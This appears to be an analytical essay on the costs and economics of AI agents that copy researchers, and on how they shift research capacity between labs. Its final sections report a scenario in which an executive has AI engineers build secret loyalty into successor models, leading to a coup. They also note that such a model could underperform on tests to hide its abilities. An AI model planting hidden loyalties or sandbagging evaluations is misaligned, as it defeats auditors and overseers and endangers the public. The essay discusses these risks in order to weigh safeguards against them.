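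Actual spending is a better guide. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. Dividing that by 5.7 agent-days gives about $420 for eight hours, which is probably too low, because 5.7 is probably an average and average spending is higher than the median. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400, so the average must be at least $3,260. That works out to a minimum of about $72 an hour, or $630,000 for a year without breaks.

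| Basis of the estimate | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| List prices and guessed token use | $9 | $79,000 |
| The agents of Kirgis and colleagues | under about $11 | under about $100,000 |
| Anthropic's nine agents | $22.50 | $197,000 |
| OpenAI's researchers, October 2026 | at least $72 | at least $630,000 |
| An employee who costs $1.5 million | $750 | $1.5 million |

The employee in the last row works 2,000 hours a year, while the agents work all 8,760. The $1.5 million is OpenAI's average stock compensation per employee in 2025. Even the most expensive agent costs $72 an hour, which is less than a tenth of the employee's hourly cost and below the $100 to $1,000 an hour at which Shulman valued such work.

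But an hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a researcher's. If a task would take either of them three hours, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, each attempt costs about $215 and each success about $470. If a researcher spends half an hour checking every attempt, that adds $815 per success. The total is almost $1,300, compared with $2,250 for a researcher to do the task by hand. The lab saves over 40%, but most of the remaining cost is the researcher's time. A copy that needed no checking would be worth much more than today's agents, even at the same price per hour.

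### The price of its experiments

A copy would need a budget for experiments too. If a quarter of Anthropic's compute for training and research goes to experiments, the company was spending about $3 billion a year on them in early 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how many people share that budget. The average would be about $1.1 million per person a year if half of its 5,300 employees do, or about $4.7 million if 12% do, which was research's share of its job openings.

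Giving a copy the same experiment budget as a person leads to these yearly costs:

| | Researcher | AI copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or tokens | $1.5 million | $0.63 million |
| Total with $1.1 million of experiments | $2.6 million | $1.7 million |
| Total with $4.7 million of experiments | $6.2 million | $5.3 million |

Experiments make up most of the copy's cost in both cases, so replacing a researcher with a copy saves only about a third of the total in one case and a seventh in the other. That is a much smaller difference than the one between $72 and $750 an hour. The token figure may be too high, since list prices are well above what it costs a lab to run the chips.

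The table also understates what a copy's experiments could cost. A copy works over four times as many hours as a person, so if it used experiments at the same hourly rate, it would need between $5 million and $20 million of them a year. A lab could give it less. If the same $3 billion were split among 10,000 copies, each would have at most $300,000 of experiments, around a quarter of the lower estimate for a person. Whether the copies could still do good work depends on Aschenbrenner's claim that careful researchers need far fewer experiments. The agents that tested their ideas on tiny datasets and then stopped early are a reason to doubt that they could.

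Tokens will probably make up an even smaller share of a copy's cost in future. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the tokens for today's $630,000 agent would cost $48,000 in a year and under $4,000 a year later. Experiments probably won't get cheaper nearly as fast if they have to grow with the largest models. If a copy's experiments still cost $1.1 million, tokens would fall from 36% of its total cost to 4% after one year, and from then on even free tokens would hardly change the total.

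But labs keep moving to newer models. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day, when agents were working 3.1 days for every day a researcher worked. That puts the cost of eight hours of agent work at about $190, compared with $420 in October by the same rough method. Researchers presumably switched to more expensive models or let their agents use more tokens. The first AI system able to do a top researcher's whole job is therefore likely to be expensive to run, and a lab might have to wait a year or two before it could afford to run very large numbers of them.

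## Whether copies would spread research capacity or concentrate it

A company with plenty of money and chips still has to outbid OpenAI or Anthropic for the best researchers. AI copies could let it rent the same skill by the hour, or download it if a developer published an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy and run. The company would keep a downloaded model, while it could lose a top researcher to a rival, as happened when OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer.

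New abilities also tend to spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that whatever the best models can do will be widely available in less than a year. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's models, makes the same prediction about that model's hacking skills, and says they will reach competitors first and eventually open models. If a model able to do a researcher's whole job followed this pattern, universities and small companies would have one within about a year of the first lab.

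By then the first lab might be far ahead. If its copies made progress ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner predicted, a model one year behind would lack ten years of progress at the old pace. Labs also use their best models before anyone else can. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents roughly quadrupled between July and late August 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

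Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) predicts that the number of frontier labs will shrink. Training costs are rising beyond what most companies can pay, and the first lab to automate its research could pull away from the rest. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, though this doesn't show how far behind other labs were.

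### Two labs with the same model

Copies also need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. Suppose a large lab has a million chips and a small one has 100,000. Each employs 1,000 equally good researchers and uses the same share of its chips for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, with Ho and Whitfill's weight of about a third on labour, ten times the compute gives the large lab 4.6 times the research effort.

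Now both labs download the same model, which can do a researcher's whole job. Each takes a tenth of its chips away from serving customers and runs one copy on each chip, so the small lab gets 10,000 copies and the large lab gets 100,000. The copies do all the research from then on. If the small lab's effort with human researchers counts as 1, the results are:

| | Small lab | Large lab | Large lab's lead |
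|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on 1,000 people | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6-fold |
| Both run copies | 2.2 | 22 | 10-fold |
| Only the large lab has the model | 1 | 22 | 22-fold |

Open weights spread capacity here by cutting the large lab's lead from 22-fold to tenfold, but that is still over twice the lead it had when both labs relied on people. A small lab with enough money can hire as many people as a large one, whereas the number of copies it can run depends on how many chips it has. Even with its copies, the small lab does less than half as much research as the large lab did without any.

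Because the large lab has ten times as much labour and ten times as much compute, its tenfold lead holds however well one can replace the other. But the lead assumes that the lab can find useful work for 100,000 copies. If λ, the parallelisation penalty, is 0.5, ten times the effort makes progress only 3.2 times as fast. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could matter even more. If no lab could make use of more than 10,000 copies, the large lab's lead would fall back to 4.6-fold, all of it from experiments.

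A group that downloads a model still needs compute for those experiments. Epoch AI's review of 2025 reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, a much larger share than The Information's ratio implies. If the higher figure is right, a group with the model but few chips would be unable to do most of what a frontier lab uses its compute for.

### Who has the chips

The leading labs are much closer to one another than the two in the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each was using in December 2025, measured as the number of H100 chips with the same computing power:

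| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. The same formula would give OpenAI twice the research effort if both had equal numbers of human researchers, and 2.8 times if both used copies of the same model. So copying alone wouldn't let one of these labs get far ahead of the others unless it kept a much better model to itself.

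The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were running worldwide, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. The five labs therefore had 38% to 51% of the total, and Epoch AI thinks their share was probably under half. The rest served smaller AI companies, open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or adverts, among other uses. An open model able to do research could run on many of those chips, so research capacity could spread well beyond the five labs.

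Compute may become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If the two companies together began with 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and it extends a trend from very little data. Once the two companies had used up most of the available supply, they could grow only as fast as the industry built chips.

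OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and DeepMind probably used a little less than half of Google's share.

If copies made research skill easy to get, the companies that benefit most might be those with more chips than good ideas for using them. SpaceXAI, for example, has agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data center with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. If SpaceXAI could have downloaded researchers as good as Anthropic's, it might have preferred to keep the chips.

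### Workers copied from a few hundred people

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes in detail what an economy of copied workers might look like. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software, which he calls an em. In his scenario, anyone with the hardware can copy an em or run it faster, but nobody understands brains well enough to make more than small changes to one. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

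In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says most ems (emulated human brains) would be copies of the best few hundred humans, because employers would copy whoever does a job best. These workers would be as exceptional as today's Olympic champions, yet they would earn very little. Hanson predicts that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments, almost all wages will fall to within roughly four times the cost of the hardware. Wages would fall because an employer who thinks one em charges too much could run a copy of another.

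Human researchers' pay could also fall. If agents at October's minimum price of $72 an hour could do the whole job, a person working 2,000 hours a year could hardly charge more than $144,000 for the same work.

Hanson assumes that workers can be copied cheaply and exactly, which fits AI systems well. He also assumes that nobody can redesign the worker, which does not fit, because developers redesign models constantly and AI researchers work on finding better designs. Hanson expects innovation to matter less to ems than it does to us, since their economy grows mainly by building more hardware and filling it with more workers, but a lab that uses copies to do research does so in order to innovate.

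In Hanson's world, wages collapse because many originals compete for the same work. That assumption fits AI only if good models are widely available. If one lab owned the only model able to do frontier research, it could charge almost as much as a human researcher costs, or refuse to sell access at all. Either way, the lab would keep most of the value of the cheap labour. If several open-weight models had similar ability, the price would fall towards the cost of the chips, as Hanson predicts.

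### Where abundant genius is worth using

Humans have to retire in Hanson's scenario, but the best of them still have work to do in *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025). In its model, questions lie along a line around a single known answer, and a manager decides who tackles each one. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, so they do well near it and are useless beyond a certain distance. Geniuses can work out the exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with the square of its distance from the known answer.

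If *d* is the distance from the known answer, each answer is worth

- 1 − *d*/*q* from a routine worker, or nothing if *d* is greater than *q*
- 1 − *ηd*² from a human genius
- 1 − *η*ₐ*d*² from an AI genius.

Here *q* is how far routine workers can extrapolate, and *η* and *η*ₐ measure how hard people and AI find it to create new knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI finds this at least as hard as people do. With *q* at 0.4, *η* at 1 and *η*ₐ at 2, the values are:

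| Distance | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A manager with only a few human geniuses should start them at a distance of 0.4, just where routine workers give up. They add the most there, 0.84, compared with 0.24 at 0.1 and 0.75 at 0.5. Once AI geniuses are unlimited, the human geniuses should move out to 0.5, where their lead over AI is largest, and AI takes over everything closer in. The manager at first leaves routine workers where they are, but AI eventually replaces them too, because it outperforms them at every distance in this example.

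This partly resembles AI research today, where agents do much of the routine engineering and people still supply most of the key ideas. But the model assumes an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, while a lab's supply depends on its chips. It also assumes that each answer is used only once. In AI research, a good answer, such as a better optimizer, reduces the compute needed to train every later model.

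The model's least realistic assumption is that geniuses can get the exact answer by thinking harder, without running an experiment. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Agrawal and Gans themselves warning that an AI's solutions may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production," so organisations will have to test them. In AI research, a radical idea may need a much larger test than a small change to existing code. A lab with thousands of brilliant copies might therefore get the most from them on ideas that need only small tests, even if their more ambitious ideas were just as good.

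### What researchers could earn

Pay for work that AI can copy should fall, but pay for other work could rise for a while. *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* describes an economy in which machines can duplicate ordinary labour and capital but not what it calls genius. It finds that better technology can then lower ordinary wages, because the shortage of genius increasingly limits growth.

Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's essay on superstars that as research at the labs comes to mean managing many AIs, people with deep intuition and years of management experience will gain the most. He thinks even $100 million a year might not be enough for some of them. Suppose each agent does work worth $600,000 a year. A manager who makes each one 10% more productive adds $300,000 a year with five agents and $30 million with 500. That premium lasts only until an AI system can manage the agents equally well.

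In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on the model of Agrawal and colleagues, Garicano (2025) argues that pay depends on whether chips are scarce and whether AI can work without people. While chips are scarce, people keep their value because they save computation, and those who know more than the AI solve the problems it can't. Labs seem to be in this situation now. If chips became plentiful and AI could work alone, anyone who knew less than the AI would lose their job. If they were plentiful but every task still needed a person, all the income would go to workers, and the best would earn only a little more than the rest.

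Garicano uses radiology as an example of the last case. By 2017, software was beating radiologists on some benchmarks, yet their pay and the demand for them are at record highs, partly because legal liability keeps a person involved in every case. A lab that trusts its agents faces less outside pressure to keep a person involved in every experiment.

Even before AI can do a researcher's whole job, labs may move compute from ordinary researchers to the best ones. Suppose five researchers each run ten experiments a month. The best researcher gets an insight from three of her experiments and the others get two each, for a total of 11. She can't run more because writing the code and watching the runs take up her time. If agents did that work, she could choose all 50 experiments and get 15 insights, provided her judgement held up over so many. The other four would lose their compute even though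 AI couldn't fully replace them.

A commenter on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI* argues that progress will stay limited by how fast senior researchers think and talk to one another, whatever agents do for them. If so, their time will become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Agent use is already very uneven. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage used more than $7,000 of agent time a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher (OpenAI 2026). However, the heaviest users aren't necessarily the best researchers, and agent time isn't the same as compute for experiments.

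### Researchers who can refuse

Scarce researchers have power over their employers. They can object to a project, report wrongdoing, or quit and take what they know to a rival. A lab has to take these threats seriously because replacing a researcher is slow and expensive. If it could replace researchers with AI copies, it could ignore most of the threats.

Forethought argues that replacing human workers with AI would remove an old check on leaders. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out illegal or unethical orders. An AI workforce could be built to obey one person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers want ethical limits too, but management argues these would hurt productivity.

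After most of the staff have gone, the chief executive could order the AIs doing the engineering to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually an army might buy robots or drones that run on such a model, and the executive could use them to seize power. Seizing power this way would require AI far more capable than today's and a military willing to rely on it. Making the models secretly loyal would require much less, and with few people left inside the lab, perhaps nobody would notice.

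Employers might not need to plan for obedience. Econlib (2016), in a critique of Hanson, asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of humble workaholics who serve without complaint. A lab has more control than Hanson's employers because it can train a model to be compliant instead of searching for a compliant person. It could also train its copies to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends, and 100,000 copies that all refused might be a stronger check than a few hundred employees. But whoever controls the training could make every copy stop refusing at once.

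Human staff are also an imperfect check. Many would lose a fortune in unvested shares by leaving, and they may share their leaders' interests. Anthropic has a trust meant to oversee it in the public interest, but thezvi notes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

People who think labs can stay accountable even with copies can point to other checks. Laws still bind a company with no researchers, its board can dismiss the chief executive, and outside auditors can inspect its models. Forethought wants auditors to search models, training data and code for secret loyalties. It also recommends security that holds against a lab's own executives, and sharing access to the best models among several independent bodies. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many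 of these safeguards, but not all of them without help.

How well such checks would work depends partly on how independent they are. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. Auditors also depend on people to tell them where to look, and they may not be free to publish what they find, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. In a lab run by copies, auditors, possibly with weaker AI of their own, would have to question systems that the lab had trained. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could do badly on tests to hide what it can do.

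Sharing the best models widely would weaken any one lab's hold on them, but it carries risks too. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* argues that as hacking skills spread, fewer people will be needed to disrupt a country's infrastructure, which could make some kinds of coup easier.

Control over chips offers a check on AI companies that doesn't depend on their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a court or government could order the cloud companies to cut them off. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, so a government would have to act against them directly.
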